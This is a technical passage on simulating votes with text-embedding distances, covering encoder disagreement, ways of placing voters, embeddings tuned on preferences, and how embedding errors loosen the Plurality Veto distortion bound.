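Each encoder gives the correct ballot for four of the five residents. Encoder 1 gives the wrong ballot for resident 5, so A wins by four votes to one. Encoder 2 gives the wrong ballot for resident 3, so B wins by three votes to two. Both sets of distances satisfy the four-point inequality, and each winner has the smallest total distance under its own encoder, which makes both ratios 1. The organisers therefore cannot use the ratios to decide which winner to adopt.

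Differences between two encoders do not necessarily cancel out, even in a larger vote. Each encoder gives a statement only one embedding, so if a second encoder puts it slightly closer to the wording that most residents use, many ballots change in the same direction. If A leads B by 55 to 45, moving six ballots from A to B reverses the result.

Organisers can run the simulated vote with several encoders and see whether the winner changes. They should choose the encoders before seeing any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes their preferred statement win. The encoders should also be dissimilar. Caspari and colleagues found that BGE-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large produce almost the same embeddings, so agreement among those three is little more evidence than one result alone. Agreement among dissimilar encoders is better evidence, but they may still share an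 error, as several did on the hard triplets.

### Cosines that depend on arbitrary training choices

For some models, training does not determine the cosines between vectors, even when the model and its data are fixed. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models used to recommend films or products. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector and uses the inner product of the two to predict how much the user will like the item. Multiplying one entry of every user's vector by some number and dividing the same entry of every item's vector by that number changes the cosines without changing any prediction.

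Here are three versions of one such model, with a voter as the user and statements A and B as the items.

| Version | Voter | A | B | Inner product with A and with B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 3 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | 3 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

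All three versions predict that the voter likes A and B equally. By cosine, A and B tie in version 1, A is ahead in version 2, and B is ahead in version 3. If the training procedure uses only the products, it does not favor one version over another.

Steck and colleagues prove this for a common training method that penalises large products. In an extreme case, a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. A second common method, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosines. They expect similar problems in deep networks, such as text encoders, but their proofs cover only linear models. They suggest training the model on cosines from the start as a remedy.

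Bouhsine (2026) builds on this remedy in his reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. He argues that requiring embeddings to have length one during training removes the ambiguity, because a rescaled embedding would no longer have length one. Rescaling them to length one after training does not remove it, because the arbitrary choice has already affected their directions. His proof overlooks some special cases. For example, multiplying the first entries of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) by 1.22 and their second entries by 0.71 keeps both at length one but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. This works only because both embeddings satisfy the same equation, which the embeddings of thousands of varied texts would be unlikely to do by accident.

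*Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) proves that if a model scales both kinds of vector to length one, the only linear transformations that preserve every cosine are rotations (and reflections), which also preserve all distances. The ambiguity probably doesn't affect most text encoders because, according to *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025), scaling to length one is widespread in contrastive training. But the result covers only a single trained model. Two encoders with length-one embeddings can still learn different cosines from different data, and neither encoder's cosines have to match voters' preferences.

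### Placing a voter by their own text

Most of the evidence on embeddings and votes uses an anchor text that the voter wrote, and such a text can contain too little information about the voter's preference. A resident who writes "Something has to change on this street" could want any of several plans, and no encoder can recover that preference from the sentence.

Too little signal in the anchor text was the second most common cause, after surface similarity, of the 913 errors that GPT-4o classified for Blair and colleagues. GPT-4o attributed 20.5% of the errors to it and 16.9% to fine distinctions of value. The share with too little signal was 73% in Bowling Green, where comments are short, but 6% in the surveys, where people wrote more. The classification covers only one encoder, but a difference this large suggests that organisers can gain more by asking for longer texts than by looking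 for a better encoder.

Very short texts can also have a meaning that only insiders recognise. In the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, the best encoder placed the one-word statement "Education" correctly but misplaced "Psychiatry", which the experts had read as a statement of what was wrong with an institution, not as a topic.

Encoders may also serve some groups of voters worse than others. Rystrøm and colleagues scored how well the best encoders matched the experts on politicians' statements, and found that the scores differed by up to 0.068 between parties. The difference persisted after they controlled for the statements' length and wording. It is small, but in a simulated vote it would cause more errors in some parties' ballots than in others.

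People who vote without writing anything have no anchor text, so Blair and colleagues had to leave them out of the Polis data. They used only participants who had written at least one comment and voted on at least five others. If people who write differ from those who only vote, a simulated vote based on anchor texts is biased toward the people who write.

### Averaging several texts

When a voter has written several texts, their embeddings are usually averaged. Blair and colleagues did this for three Remesh discussions and grouped participants by their average positions. With sentence-T5-XL, participants agreed with comments from their own group more often than with other comments, by 1.4 to 9.7 percentage points depending on the discussion and the number of groups. Shuffling people between groups reduced the difference to at most half a percentage point. The averages therefore contain some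 information about what people approve of, though not much.

The average of several embeddings of length one is shorter than one unless they all point the same way. Two embeddings at right angles have an average of length 0.71, and two opposite embeddings have an average of length 0, which has no direction and is equally far from every statement. If the average has length L, its straight-line distance to any statement is between 1 − L and 1 + L. A voter represented by the average of varied texts is therefore never at distance 0 from a statement, even one that says exactly what they want.

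Scaling a voter's average back to length one does not change the ballots, because the statements all have length one, but it can change the totals. When the organisers add up squared distances without scaling, a voter's influence on which statement has the lowest total is proportional to L, so someone whose texts cover many subjects counts for less than someone who makes the same point every time. Scaling gives both the same influence, but when L is small, a slight change in one text can turn the voter's position by a large angle.

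Averaging also makes a voter who would accept either of two extremes appear to prefer the middle. Suppose the embeddings of statements A, B and C point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the resident who wants the street either fully closed or fully open has written one text at 0 degrees and another at 90. The average of the two texts' embeddings points at 45 degrees, so the simulated ballot ranks B first, although the resident ranks it last.

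Averaging the chord distances from a voter's texts to each statement works better here. The average is 0.71 for A and C and 0.77 for B, so B correctly comes last. These averages always satisfy the four-point inequality, because it holds for any choice of one text per voter and averaging preserves it.

Using the distance from a statement to the nearest of a voter's texts would describe this resident even better, but it can break the inequality. Suppose voter v′ has one text at distance 0.1 from statement y and another at 0.1 from statement x, while voter v has a single text, at distance 0.1 from y and 1.2 from x. The inequality fails because 1.2 is greater than 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1.

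### Demographic descriptions and stated principles

Organisers who have no texts from the voters might describe them instead, for example as "a car owner with two children". Blair and colleagues observe that organisers of deliberations often use demographic categories as a coarse proxy for views when they balance small groups. The proxy is riskier for a simulated ballot, because all voters with the same description get the same ranking.

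Suppose that 60 of 100 residents own a car. Of these, 35 oppose closing the street and 25 support it, while all 40 residents without a car support it. In a real vote, the closure would pass by 65 to 35. Now suppose the encoder places each description nearest to the statement that most people in that category prefer. All 60 car owners are then counted as opponents, and the closure loses by 60 to 40. The encoder represents each group's majority correctly, so a better encoder would not help. A more detailed persona would separate the car owners from one another, but the details might have nothing to do with the closure. For example, a description that mentions a love of gardening could be placed near a statement about planting trees.

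A stated principle, such as "Decisions should be made locally", comes closer to a preference. But an encoder can rank concrete proposals by it only if the embeddings reflect what the principle implies, which may require knowledge of how institutions work. In the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, one statement was a complaint that central regulation left municipalities too little freedom. The experts placed it nearer to a complaint about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law than to one about social inequality, because they knew that the Budget Law is a form of central regulation. The best encoder placed it nearer to the complaint about social inequality.

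People can also share a principle but disagree about what follows from it. The cyclist and the shopkeeper might both write "The street should serve the people who depend on it". Software would then give them the same position and the same ballot, and it might rank the vague statement first because that text is most similar to the principle.

### Short positions and long responses

When the candidates are model responses, a stakeholder's position may be a single sentence, while each response is several hundred words long. Most of each response is explanation, qualification or background, so the part the stakeholder cares about may have little effect on its embedding.

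As a rough model, suppose that a response's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings. Suppose also that two ten-sentence responses differ in only one sentence, which recommends the closure in one response and opposes it in the other. If the embeddings of those two sentences have a cosine of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart, and the embeddings of the two responses are only 0.063 apart. By the triangle inequality, a voter's distances to the two responses can then differ by at most 0.063. A change of tone in all ten sentences could move the response's embedding ten times as far.

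The encoder may not process the whole response. Of the 19 encoders that Caspari and colleagues list, 16 accept at most 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 words of English. Software commonly cuts off the rest without warning, so the embedding may not include a recommendation at the end of a long response.

One solution is to split each response into passages and average the voter's distances to them. Averaging preserves the four-point inequality here, as it does for a voter with several texts. Using only the distance to the nearest passage can violate it, because a response with one passage for the cyclist and another for the shopkeeper would be close to both, like the vague statement.

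### Encoders that treat queries and passages differently

Developers of search encoders often handle the length mismatch by giving a text one embedding as a query and another as a passage. For e5-large-v2, the user puts the word "query" or "passage" before the text. Voyage's encoders have a setting for this, and BGE-large adds an instruction to queries only. In their comparison, Blair and colleagues encoded anchor texts as queries and statements as passages wherever an encoder was built for this. They report that encoding both the same way understates what these encoders can do.

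The four-point inequality still holds. If q(v) is the query embedding of voter v's text and p(x) is the passage embedding of statement x, the straight-line distance between them is

d(v,x) = |q(v) − p(x)|.

All these vectors are points in one space, so the route from q(v) to p(y) to q(v′) to p(x) can't be shorter than the direct line from q(v) to p(x). Plurality Veto's factor of 3 therefore still applies to these distances.

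An encoder that embeds queries and passages differently can place a text at a positive distance from itself. This matters when every participant's own statement is on the ballot, because the factor then falls from 3 to 2 only if each participant is at distance 0 from their own statement. If participants are at distance 0.3 from their own statement and at least 0.6 from all the others, α is 0.5 and the factor is 2.5. Participants may also rank another statement above their own. For example, if someone's text is at 0 degrees as a query and at 20 degrees as a passage, a rival statement at 10 degrees is closer to the query.

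The difference between the two kinds of embedding can also favour certain statements. Suppose that encoding a text as a query adds the same vector h to its embedding. For statements of length one, the ranking then depends on

(v + h) · x = v · x + h · x.

The last term is the same for every voter, so a large h · x helps a statement with all of them, whatever they wrote. If h · x is 0.1 for A and 0 for B, every voter who preferred B by less than 0.1 switches to A.

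Some encoders also accept a written instruction describing the task, and its wording can affect the results. Blair and colleagues gave Stella-en-1.5B an instruction to find statements with the same stance and underlying values. It scored 52.7%, compared with 52.8% with its standard instruction for comparing sentences and 49.4% with its standard search instruction. An instruction to look for agreement was therefore not enough to make the encoder measure it. Rystrøm and colleagues tried ten combinations of instruction and context per encoder, and the largest gain over their default was 0.08 on their scale of agreement.

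### Points fitted to past votes

If voters have already voted on other statements, organisers can place each voter at the position that best explains those votes, without using anchor texts. Blair and colleagues trace this approach to political scientists who estimate legislators' positions from roll-call votes.

If the statements keep their text embeddings and a voter can be placed anywhere, some position will match almost any set of votes on a few statements, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the position is right. Many positions fit five past votes equally well but rank a sixth statement differently. Organisers therefore have to test the position on votes they did not use to find it.

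A map built from votes alone, like the one on Polis, has few dimensions and leaves fewer choices to whoever builds it. But it can't include a statement that nobody has voted on yet, such as one a language model has just drafted. Past votes may also be about a different issue, and a resident's votes on parking fees may be weak evidence of their view on the closure.

A fitting method that learns vectors for voters and statements from their inner products alone can also bring back the ambiguity that Steck and colleagues described, because cosines between those vectors can depend on an arbitrary rescaling, as in the table with three versions. Ranking the statements by inner product avoids this problem, but inner products are not distances, and the costs derived from them do not always satisfy the four-point inequality.

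## Distances trained on preferences

Fitting a voter's position to past votes moves the voter but leaves the encoder's distances unchanged. Blair and colleagues tried two ways of changing the distances themselves. They retrained encoders on artificial hard triplets, without using votes, and they used the votes on a topic to identify the embedding directions that matter for that topic.

### Ideal points and the Bradley-Terry model

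Both methods rest on the ideal-point model, in which each person has an ideal point in the same space as the options and prefers options nearer to it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) credits the model to Coombs, who proposed it in psychology. Political scientists have long used it. Poole and Rosenthal applied it to legislators' roll-call votes in 1985, and in 2020 Vafa, Naidu and Blei combined it with a topic model, which sorts texts by the themes in their vocabulary.

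When people vote on texts, an encoder can supply each text's position. The PAL paper treats this as a mild assumption, but calls it a strong assumption that a ready-made distance between those positions matches human judgment. PAL therefore learns a transformation of the embeddings from people's choices.

The simplest transformation multiplies every embedding by a matrix L, which can stretch some directions, shrink others and delete the rest. The straight-line distance between the transformed embeddings is called a Mahalanobis distance, and it always satisfies the four-point inequality because it is a distance between points. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, learn such a distance together with one user's ideal point from answers to questions like "Do you prefer A or B?" Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*,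 extend this to many users, who each have their own ideal point but share one distance. They consider a shared distance reasonable because people often agree on which items are similar even when they like different ones. The vague statement about the street is a counterexample to that agreement, since the cyclist and the shopkeeper each read it as their own plan.

People do not always choose the nearer option, so a model of their choices needs some randomness. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring one option rises with the difference in utility. If U(p) and U(n) are a voter's utilities for statements p and n,

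probability of preferring p to n = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(p) − U(n)))).

The probability is 50% when the utilities are equal, 73% when p's utility is higher by 1 and 95% when it is higher by 3. Researchers fit the model by looking for the distance that makes the observed choices most probable. Equivalently, they minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average of log(1 + exp(−(U(p) − U(n)))) over all pairs in which someone preferred p to n.

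### Tuning an encoder on hard triplets

For the retraining, Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues from the Habermas machine's data and the debating site Kialo, using a language model to filter out topics that were not genuine policy disputes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each issue, from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then turned a sample of these opinions into hard triplets, following the instructions used for the test triplets.

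The training adjusts the encoder to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss on these triplets, with cosine similarity as the utility:

log(1 + exp(−(s(a,p) − s(a,n)))),

where a is the original opinion, p the agreeing version in different words and n the reversed version in similar words. In the example about religion and politics, tuning changed the cosine of the agreeing version from 0.82 to 0.81 and that of the reversed version from 0.87 to 0.79, so the loss fell from 0.718 to 0.683. The order is now right, but by a margin of only 0.02.

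Tuning sentence-T5-XL took only 750 triplets, 46 update steps and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Blair and colleagues stopped early for a reason that follows from their theorem.

### What Theorem 1 shows

The theorem uses the split of the cosine margin into a preference part P and a nuisance part N. A scorer could give the nuisance part a weight λ, so that its margin is P + λN. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1, and a scorer that ignores nuisance has λ = 0.

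The theorem assumes that, among triplets whose embeddings have the same preference parts, N is zero or negative on average, and negative for at least some of them. This means that wording and style tend to favour the wrong statement. The theorem concludes that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is lower for every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 than for λ = 1.

The proof uses the slope of the expected loss as a function of λ. At λ = 0, this slope is the average of −N / (1 + exp(P)). It is positive because N is negative on average and the denominator is positive and depends only on the preference parts. The loss on each triplet is convex in λ, so its slope never decreases as λ grows. The expected loss therefore keeps rising from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

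The same argument shows that λ = 0 is not the best weight, because the slope of the loss there is positive and a slightly negative weight gives a lower loss. In the three-number example from the section on disagreement and wording, where P is 0.157 and N is −0.184, the loss is 0.707 for λ = 1, 0.618 for λ = 0 and 0.537 for λ = −1. An encoder with a negative weight would count unfamiliar wording as a sign of agreement, which is why Blair and colleagues stopped training before the loss stopped falling.

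The theorem applies to the loss on hard triplets, not on real votes. If people who agree tend to use the same words, N is positive on average in real votes. The slope at λ = 0 is then negative, so a scorer that gives wording some positive weight has a lower loss than one that ignores it. The theorem also keeps the preference part fixed and changes only λ, whereas retraining can change the whole encoder. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether tuning helps with real votes.

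### How much the tuning helps

Blair and colleagues tuned four encoders and tested them on the same real votes and hard triplets as the original versions. The table gives the percentage of triplets ordered correctly.

| Encoder | Real votes, before | Real votes, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
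| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

After training, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base still put the contradiction nearer in more than two thirds of the hard triplets. Gains on real votes are small even for e5-large-v2, which improved by 52 points on hard triplets but by only 2.6 points on real votes. Few real ballots contain a near-copy of a voter's own text with the opposite meaning, so correcting the error on hard triplets changes few of them.

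For sentence-T5-XL, the gain is even smaller when every participant counts equally, with accuracy rising from 65.6% to 67.6%. The tuned encoder was more accurate than the original for 52% of participants and less accurate for 31%. In Bowling Green, accuracy rose by 7.5 points when each triplet counted equally but by only 0.7 points when each participant did, so people who voted on many statements probably account for most of that gain. On the chatbot survey, the share of correct triplets fell from 69.7% to 65.9%.

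A high score on hard triplets could be misleading, because an encoder that simply favoured different wording would pass them all. Blair and colleagues helped to rule this out by varying the wording of the two rewrites in the training triplets and testing each tuned encoder as before.

| Agreeing version in training | Reversed version in training | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| different words | similar words | 68.5 | 79.9 |
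| similar words | similar words | 66.8 | 78.9 |
| different words | different words | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| similar words | different words | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| no training | no training | 65.2 | 48.3 |

When both versions used similar words, the agreeing version shared more of its vocabulary with the original than the reversed version did (91% against 70%). An encoder trained on these triplets could not have learned to favour unfamiliar wording, yet it reached 78.9% on the hard triplets, so it must have become more sensitive to stance.

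This result also suggests that the theorem explains only part of the improvement. The theorem assumes that wording favours the wrong statement. When the training triplets instead paired an agreeing version in similar words with a reversed version in different words, accuracy on hard triplets still rose by 23 points, compared with 32 for the full method. Setting wording against stance had a clearer benefit on real votes, where training without that conflict left accuracy slightly below that of the untrained encoder. A separate run with training settings chosen for triplets without the conflict reached 67.0%, so about half of the gain on real votes does not require hard triplets.

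The method does not depend much on which language model writes the training triplets. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the tuned encoder scored 68.1% on real votes and 80.3% on hard triplets, even though GPT-4o had written the hard triplets. Mistakes in the training data also do limited harm. Swapping the two versions in 10% of the triplets left accuracy on real votes almost unchanged at 68.5%, and swapping them in half of the triplets returned it to about the level of the untuned encoder.

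### A projection fitted to votes on one topic

If people have already voted on some statements about a topic, researchers can use those votes to fit a distance for that topic alone. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL as it was and looked for a matrix L that turns each embedding into 20 numbers. A voter with anchor embedding a has the utility

U(v,x) = −|La − Lx|²

for a statement with embedding x, and L is chosen to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on the votes.

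In the three-number example, suppose L keeps only the first number, the stance, and multiplies it by 3. The anchor text and the agreeing statement are then both at 0.84, and the near-copy with the opposite stance is at −0.84. The utilities are 0 and −2.82, so the model predicts with 94% probability that the writer prefers the agreeing statement. Without the multiplication, the order would be the same but the probability would be 58%. Fitting L therefore adjusts its size to match how predictable people's choices are.

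The projection correctly orders an average of 77.6% of triplets across the 11 datasets for participants whose votes were not used to fit it. It also correctly orders 81.1% of the hard triplets, though it was not trained on any hard triplets. Because L can only reweight directions that the encoder provides, the original embeddings must contain information about preferences that cosine similarity doesn't use.

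A projection needs few dimensions and few votes to work well. In the rank comparison by Blair and colleagues, a projection onto a single line already reaches 70.1% accuracy on real votes, more than the tuned encoder. Accuracy rises to 75.4% with five dimensions and 77.6% with 20, but no further with 100. The 20-dimensional projection beats the tuned encoder with about 50 labelled triplets from the topic, and its accuracy stops rising at about 1,000.

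Fifty comparisons can improve predictions but are too few to determine the distance. Canal and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are needed to recover a shared distance exactly, even when each answer gives the exact difference between two squared distances. In d dimensions, the distance has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, which is 210 for d = 20 and 295,296 for d = 768. Each user's ideal point adds d unknowns, though anchor texts can supply these. Restricting L to 20 output dimensions reduces the number for 768-entry embeddings to about 15,000, still far more than 50. Many matrices must therefore fit the same votes about equally well, and they can give different values for distances that the votes do not constrain.

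The test is also weaker evidence about new statements than about new voters, because Blair and colleagues divided the participants, not the statements, into groups for fitting and testing. In the surveys, everyone rated statements from the same set of five to ten, so the projection could learn from other people's ratings which statements are popular. That helps to predict a new participant's ratings, but not how people will rate a statement nobody has rated yet. The hard triplets do contain new texts, and the projection's success on them suggests that it has learned something more general about stance. But no participant voted on those texts, and they differ far more sharply in stance than two drafts of a compromise would.

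Blair and colleagues also fitted the projection to the tuned encoder. Accuracy on the hard triplets rose to 87.4%, but accuracy on real votes rose only from 77.6% to 78.0%. Once votes on a topic are available, tuning the encoder first helps little with ordinary ballots.

### Whether votes favour a distance

Blair and colleagues tested the ideal-point form against three alternatives fitted to the same votes. One replaces the squared distance with an inner product. Another uses separate matrices for voters and statements. The third replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which can transform the space nonlinearly.

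| Form of the utility | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, one matrix | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Inner product, one matrix | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Squared distance, separate matrices | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Squared distance, neural network | 73.5 | 66.5 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that the ideal-point model describes real preferences well, but on real votes the inner product does as well as the distance, given that results vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points between training runs. The distance has a clear advantage only on the hard triplets, where GPT-4o wrote the statements and the researchers assumed which one the voter would prefer. They suggest it does better there because it includes the length of a statement's projected embedding, which may reflect the statement's quality. If so, the advantage comes from an extra term in the formula and has little to do with the four-point inequality.

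The neural network and the separate matrices also produce distances between points in a space, so the square roots of their costs satisfy the inequality. But both did worse than the single matrix on hard triplets, and the neural network also did worse on real votes.

No comparison of accuracies could show that preferences follow an inner product and not a distance. Let C be a number larger than the squared length of every statement's vector x. Give each statement an extra coordinate √(C − |x|²) and each voter an extra coordinate 0. The squared distance between voter a and statement x is then

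|a|² + C − 2a·x.

Only the last term differs between statements, so this distance ranks them exactly as the inner product does. Any ballot that an inner product predicts is therefore also predicted by some genuine distance, but the two can imply very different costs.

### Agreement with ratings

Training also brought cosine similarity closer to people's ratings in the three surveys. The table shows the rank correlations between the two.

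| Survey | Original encoder | Tuned encoder | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, people who wrote the original opinions | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Abortion, people in the validation survey | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.721 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 0.254 | 0.385 | 0.331 |

The tuned encoder's gains are more convincing than the projection's because it was trained without any data from these surveys. Its similarities account for about 38%, 30% and 15% of the variation in the ranks, roughly double the original encoder's share. The projection was fitted to preferences derived from the same surveys' ratings, so its correlations probably overstate how well it would predict new participants' preferences. Even with this advantage, it did worse than the tuned encoder on the chatbot survey.

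Blair and colleagues computed these correlations from cosine similarity in the projected space. The projection was fitted using squared distances, so the correlations do not test those distances.

The evidence from groups of voters is weaker. Blair and colleagues repeated their grouping of Remesh participants with the new distances. Participants' agreement with comments from their own group exceeded their agreement with other comments by an average of 5.6 percentage points with the original encoder, 6.7 with the tuned encoder and 6.6 with the projection. Blair and colleagues describe both improvements as significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the projection's improvement runs from −1.3 to 3.1 points, which includes zero.

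### The trained distances under the three assumptions

Chord and angular distances satisfy the four-point inequality for any encoder, including a tuned one. For the projection, |La − Lx| also satisfies it, but the fitted cost is the square of that distance. Plurality Veto guarantees a factor of 9 for the squared distance, instead of 3. Organisers could define the cost as the unsquared distance and claim the factor of 3. The simulated ballots would stay the same, but the cost would no longer be the one the model fitted.

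The choice between squared and plain distance as the cost is partly an assumption about how sure people are of their preferences. Suppose one voter is at distances 1 and 2 from two statements and another is at distances 3 and 4. With squared distance, the first voter prefers the nearer statement with probability 95% and the second with probability 99.9%. With plain distance, both probabilities are 73%. Squared distance thus implies that, for the same difference in distance, people are surer of their choice between two statements they dislike than between two they like. Researchers could check this against votes, but the comparison of forms does not include plain distance.

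The second assumption, that voters rank statements by distance, holds more often than with the original encoder but still fails often. The tuned version of sentence-T5-XL puts 31% of real pairs in the wrong order, and the projection 22%. On a ballot with five statements, which has ten pairs, that is about 3.1 errors for the tuned model and 2.2 for the projection, compared with 3.5 for the original encoder. Accuracy also varies by topic. The share of pairs the projection orders correctly ranges from 67.0% in the discussion of foreign intervention to 88.3% in one of the abortion surveys. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because people misread statements or vote inconsistently in ways that no distance could predict.

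Training on votes does not give different people's costs a common unit. Each comparison comes from a single voter, so adding 5 to all of that voter's costs would not change any predicted choice. Multiplying the costs by ten would make the predicted choices more certain, but the certainty of a choice doesn't measure how much the voter cares about it. A shopkeeper who would lose the business if a road closed and a passer-by with a firm opinion but little at stake might both choose to keep it open 95% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model would then give each of them a utility difference of about 3.

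PAL, the method by Chen and colleagues, represents each user's ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototype points, so a handful of comparisons can place a new user. The function that turns differences in cost into probabilities may vary between users and need not be known. PAL's predictions can therefore be right even when the scale of each user's costs is unknown. Chen and colleagues note that the learned reward is only a proxy and not a real distance.

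Blair and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training pushes pairs apart by a margin that grows with the strength of the preference, though they did not test absolute distances. The training data, however, record only which statement a person preferred, so a large margin can arise because people with similar texts nearly all made the same choice, even if none of them cared much about it.

They recommend the trained embeddings for making sense of a debate and surfacing diverse views, but warn against treating them as a perfect representation of anyone's considered judgment or basing binding decisions on them. Organisers have little reason to ignore this advice, because the projection requires votes on the topic, and people who have voted on some of the statements can usually vote on the finalists too. A platform could use the projection to choose which new statements to show people next and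 leave the decision to their votes.

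## How errors in distances and ballots weaken the bound

Even the distances that Blair and colleagues fitted to votes put more than a fifth of real pairs in the wrong order, so a guarantee for a simulated vote has to allow for errors. Suppose software fills in the ballots using an embedding distance d that is a metric, such as chord distance, but voter v's actual dissatisfaction with statement x is a different number, δ(v,x). Plurality Veto picks a winner whose total distance d from the voters is at most three times the smallest total for any statement. The bound this implies for total dissatisfaction depends on how much d and δ can differ.

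### Errors in proportion to the distance

First multiply all the embedding distances by one number, the same for every voter, so that none exceeds the real cost. Suppose that for some κ of at least 1,

d(v,x) ≤ δ(v,x) ≤ κ × d(v,x)

for every voter v and every statement x. The smallest possible κ is the largest value of δ/d divided by the smallest. If w is the winner and b is the statement with the lowest real social cost, then

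SC_δ(w) ≤ κ × SC_d(w) ≤ 3κ × SC_d(b) ≤ 3κ × SC_δ(b).

The outer steps use the two halves of the assumption, and the middle step applies the distortion theorem to d. The factor of 3 becomes 3κ. This holds even if the real costs are not distances.

The tied vote between two statements shows that 3κ can't be improved. Half the voters are at B, at distance 1 from A, and the rest are midway between A and B. Let the real costs of A be κ for the first group and κ/2 for the second, and let the real costs of B equal its distances, 0 and 1/2. If A wins the tie, the ratio of real costs is (κ + κ/2) / (1/2) = 3κ.

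Software that picks the statement with the smallest total distance, without ballots, guarantees a factor of κ by the same argument. So the encoder's errors contribute the factor of κ, and replacing distances with rankings contributes the factor of 3. If the residents rank the statements themselves, the bound is also 3κ, because δ then satisfies the relaxed four-point inequality with ρ = κ. If their real costs are distances, that bound falls to 3, however bad the encoder is.

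The chain above uses only totals over voters, so errors for individual voters can be larger than κ if they cancel in the sum. The chain still holds if the ratio SC_δ(x)/SC_d(x) varies by a factor of at most κ between statements.

### Errors of a fixed size

A factor cannot describe the error when a real cost is zero. If a resident would sign a paraphrase of their own opinion without changing a word, its cost is 0, but its embedding may still be at distance 0.4. No finite κ covers this case. Suppose instead that d and δ, in the same unit, never differ by more than ε. The average costs then satisfy

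average δ of w ≤ average d of w + ε
≤ 3 × (average d of b) + ε
≤ 3 × (average δ of b) + 4ε.

The winner's error adds ε to the bound, and the best statement's error adds 3ε because the theorem multiplies it by 3. Choosing the statement with the smallest total embedding distance would instead give an average distance of at most the best average plus 2ε. Here too, the average error over the voters only needs to be at most ε for each statement.

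The extra 4ε matters most when some statement suits nearly everyone. With chord distance and ε = 0.1, a best average cost of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.7, which is seven times the best. A best average cost of 0.6 gives a limit of 2.2. That limit rules out no statement, because chord distance is at most 2 and real costs are therefore at most 2.1.

### Why a correlation with ratings is not enough

Researchers usually report how well distances correlate with ratings, but a high correlation does not limit κ or ε. Suppose 100 residents all have the same real costs for 50 statements. For 49 of the statements, these costs are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, and the encoder's distances equal them exactly. The remaining statement has a real cost of 1, but the encoder puts it at distance 0.01 from every resident, as it might if the statement were a hub.

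In this example, the rank correlation between distance and cost is 0.88, higher than any that Blair and colleagues found in their surveys, even after training. Yet every simulated ballot ranks the worst statement first, so it wins with 50 times the cost of the best one. Here κ is 100, and ε is almost the whole length of the scale. The correlation averages over all 5,000 pairs of a resident and a statement, but a vote can depend entirely on the 100 pairs that contain the winner.

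Even a perfect correlation between distances and costs would not keep κ small. Costs of 0.01 and 5 have a perfect rank correlation with distances of 0.5 and 0.6, but κ is about 417. A correlation that uses the sizes of the ratings stays the same when we subtract a constant from every cost, but the subtraction can bring the smallest cost to zero and make κ infinite.

### The "legal" and "illegal" texts

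In Blair and colleagues' example about religion and politics, the text with the opposite stance has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original opinion, and the text with the same stance has 0.82. The corresponding chord distances are 0.51 and 0.60. Suppose every voter wrote the original opinion and these two texts are the candidates. All the simulated ballots then rank the opposite stance first, so it wins, and it is also the best candidate by embedding distance.

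Suppose, for illustration, that each voter's true cost is 5 for the opposite stance and 1 for the same stance. The winner's cost is then five times the alternative's. The ratios δ/d are 5/0.51 = 9.80 and 1/0.60 = 1.67, so κ is about 5.9. The bound 3κ is about 17.65, which is loose enough to hold whichever candidate wins.

The organisers know the embedding totals, so they can tighten the bound by replacing the worst-case 3 with the actual ratio of those totals, 0.51/0.60 = 0.85. The bound is then 0.85κ, which is exactly 5. They still need to know κ, which depends on the real costs.

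If the same stance costs each voter 0.1 instead of 1, the true ratio is 50 and the bound is about 176. As that cost approaches zero, both grow without limit, so the ratio has no finite bound. The additive version still holds, but it is uninformative here. When the costs are 5 and 0, ε is about 2.7 even with the best choice of unit, so the winner's average cost is guaranteed only to be at most 10.8, although no cost exceeds 5.

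Blair and colleagues also report the cosines for their tuned encoder and for the projection fitted to votes on the topic. With costs of 5 and 1, these cosines give the following results.

| Embedding | Chord distance to opposite stance | Chord distance to same stance | Winner | True ratio | 3κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.60 | opposite stance | 5 | 17.65 |
| Tuned | 0.65 | 0.62 | same stance | 1 | 14.3 |
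| Projection | 1.87 | 0.14 | same stance | 1 | 7.9 |

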